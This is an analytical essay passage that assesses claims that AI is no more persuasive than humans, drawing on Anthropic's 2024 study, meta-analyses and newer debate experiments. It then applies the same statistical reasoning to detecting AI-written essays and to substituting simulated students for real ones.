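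In April 2024, Anthropic reported how well its models could change people's opinions. The company collected arguments of about 250 words for and against positions on 28 topics, such as rules for AI companions. Readers rated their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading an argument for it. The human arguments had the highest average effect, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was not statistically significant. Anthropic gave this finding the heading "Claude 3 Opus is roughly as persuasive as humans". The next day, Axios left out "roughly" in its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024).

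Anthropic's claim does not meet the requirements for a finding of no difference.

- **Margin.** Anthropic set none and reported no equivalence test, only *t*-tests for a difference.
- **Sample.** Three people wrote an argument for each of 56 claims, and three readers rated each argument, which makes about 500 ratings. If each of the four prompts produced one argument per claim, Opus had about 670. Even with identical averages and independent ratings, the 90% interval would extend about 0.1 standard deviations each way. That would be enough for a margin slightly above 0.1, but not for a much stricter one.
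- **People.** The human writers were study participants with a bonus on offer for the most persuasive. Anthropic acknowledges that experts might have done better.
- **Controls.** Arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, barely changed anyone's mind. This shows that ratings did not rise by themselves, but not that the test could separate a good argument from a slightly better one.

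People could use this result as a warning that AI had caught up with humans, or as reassurance that it had not overtaken them. The reassurance is further weakened because Anthropic averaged the results over four prompts. The most persuasive prompt allowed the models to invent facts and sources, and anyone intent on misleading people would use that one.

Similar claims were common. A researcher quoted in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* calls AI messages "about as persuasive as those developed by people". *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuasion (Hedges' *g*) was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, where positive values mean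 AI was more persuasive.

This is much better evidence of parity than a single non-significant test, since the whole interval lies within 0.1 of zero. But it concerns only the average effect, and results varied between studies. Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76%, so about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. If the 12 estimates carried about equal weight, the true effect in a new experiment of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.23 to 0.28. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that range runs from a six-point advantage for people to a seven-point advantage for AI.

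The evidence was also old by the time it appeared. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average can't support a reassurance about current models.

In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents repeat the meta-analysis without people doing the searching and calculating. From 20 estimates in eight studies, the agents got an average *g* of 0.14 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.23, *I*² = 88%), which would be a small but significant advantage for AI. However, one of the studies should not have been included, because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them.

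Newer experiments give clearer evidence about how AI and human persuasion compare. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a real campaign video in August 2025. The video raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 4 to 10 points. An earlier study in a similar setting, with older models, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models.

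The comparison is useful for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement. It is less informative about whether AI argues better than people do, because the video lasted a minute at most and viewers could not ask questions, while the typical chat lasted seven turns.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI on the same task. In its experiments on attitudes, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

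| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |

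The researchers also checked whether the averages hid exceptional individuals by estimating a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two studies. The most persuasive, a coached debater, moved opinions by about 9.9 points, while AI moved them by 13.9. The claim that AI is no more persuasive than people is therefore false for these text conversations, even when AI is compared with the best persuaders the researchers could recruit.

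The finding of no difference in the last row of the table holds up well. Its 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.3 points, while the coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, so any difference was small compared with the effect. The experiment also had a good positive control. Unlimited AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points, so the experiment could detect a difference of that size. Hackenburg and colleagues did not set a margin for this comparison in advance, but a reader who would ignore a difference of 1.5 points can accept the result.

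It is not very reassuring, though, because nobody who wanted to persuade people would impose those limits. The slowed AI took a minute and a half to write each message of about 55 words. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. A company that tested only the slowed version could truthfully report parity with expert debaters and still mislead people about its product.

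Other null results in the same paper are weaker. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point. This was not significant, but the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) allows for a useful improvement. Five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect was "no longer detectable" at 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's effect had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

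Opinions are also an unreliable guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Showing that AI and humans are equally persuasive on one measure therefore would not show that they are equally persuasive on the other. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour directly, by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than professional fundraisers did.

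The AI's persuasiveness did not depend on passing as human. People rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unlimited one, yet it persuaded them less. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect. According to Stanford GSB, people are more open to hearing opposing political views when they think the views come from AI.

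### Suspected essays and manuscripts

For schools, the most important conclusion is that they should not punish anyone on a lecturer's impression alone, and it holds whether or not lecturers can tell AI text from human text better than chance. The university lecturers in Ramos's review recognised 57% of AI texts and mistook 36% of human texts for AI. Suppose they mark 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200. They will correctly suspect about 114 and wrongly suspect about 288, so roughly seven in ten of the essays they suspect will be the students' own work.

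The claim that detection is hopeless depends on showing that readers cannot tell AI text from human text, and the evidence is against it. Russell and colleagues' five experienced readers, voting together, recognised almost all of the AI articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones. By the rule of three, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, or 20 false accusations per 1,000 human-written essays. The articles were professional journalism, and student essays may be harder to judge. Such a panel could identify cases that deserve a closer look, but its verdict should not be the only evidence.

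A low number of reported AI-written essays is no more reassuring than the silence on Reddit. A school will record very few cases, however many students use AI, if examiners rarely suspect it or if they suspect it but find a formal complaint too much trouble.

Reviewers in several studies did little or no better than chance at recognising AI-written abstracts and manuscripts. An editor can't conclude from this that AI-written texts are as good as human ones, because the reviewers were judging who wrote the text, not whether it was correct. To compare quality, a journal could plant the same errors in human and AI manuscripts and count how many its reviewers find in each.

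### Replacing people with AI

Substitution claims are the most demanding, because a difference that raters cannot see may still change the result of later work. In an invented example, a company tests two versions of a tutoring program on simulated students, as developers might with a system like BEAGLE. Real students follow a hint 60% of the time and simulated ones 66%. A rater who saw only a student's response to one hint could correctly tell whether the student was real or simulated at most 53% of the time, which is within a five-point margin of chance.

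Version A of the program relies on hints. Students who follow the hint solve the problem 80% of the time, and those who don't solve it 30% of the time. Version B gives no hints, and 62% of real students and 62% of simulated students solve the problem.

| | Real students | Simulated students |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 63% |
| Version B | 62% | 62% |

Version A does better in the simulation, but real students do better with version B. Adding more simulated students would only make the company surer of the wrong answer. The company needs to know whether simulated and real students lead to the same decisions, and it can check by running some of its comparisons with both.

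Anthropic did this kind of check in its 2024 study, when it tried using models instead of people to rate how persuasive arguments were. The models' scores did not correlate well with human judgments, so the company kept using human readers. The same check would suit the AI-written exam questions that medical students and physicians could not reliably recognise. An exam board needs to know whether such questions are as difficult as human-written ones and separate strong candidates from weak ones equally well.

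The automated meta-analysis is itself a case of AI replacing people, and Taherinezhad and colleagues did compare its result with that of the human one. They describe the automated estimate of 0.14 and the human estimate of 0.02 as in close agreement, because the gap of 0.12 is within a tolerance of 0.20 that other researchers have used for repeated analyses. But this tolerance is larger than either estimate. Any automated result from −0.18 to 0.22 would have counted as agreement, whether it found people or AI more persuasive. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since the agents included a newer study that the human researchers could not have found. Still, readers would conclude from the human analysis that AI and people are about equally persuasive on average, but from the automated one that AI is slightly more persuasive.
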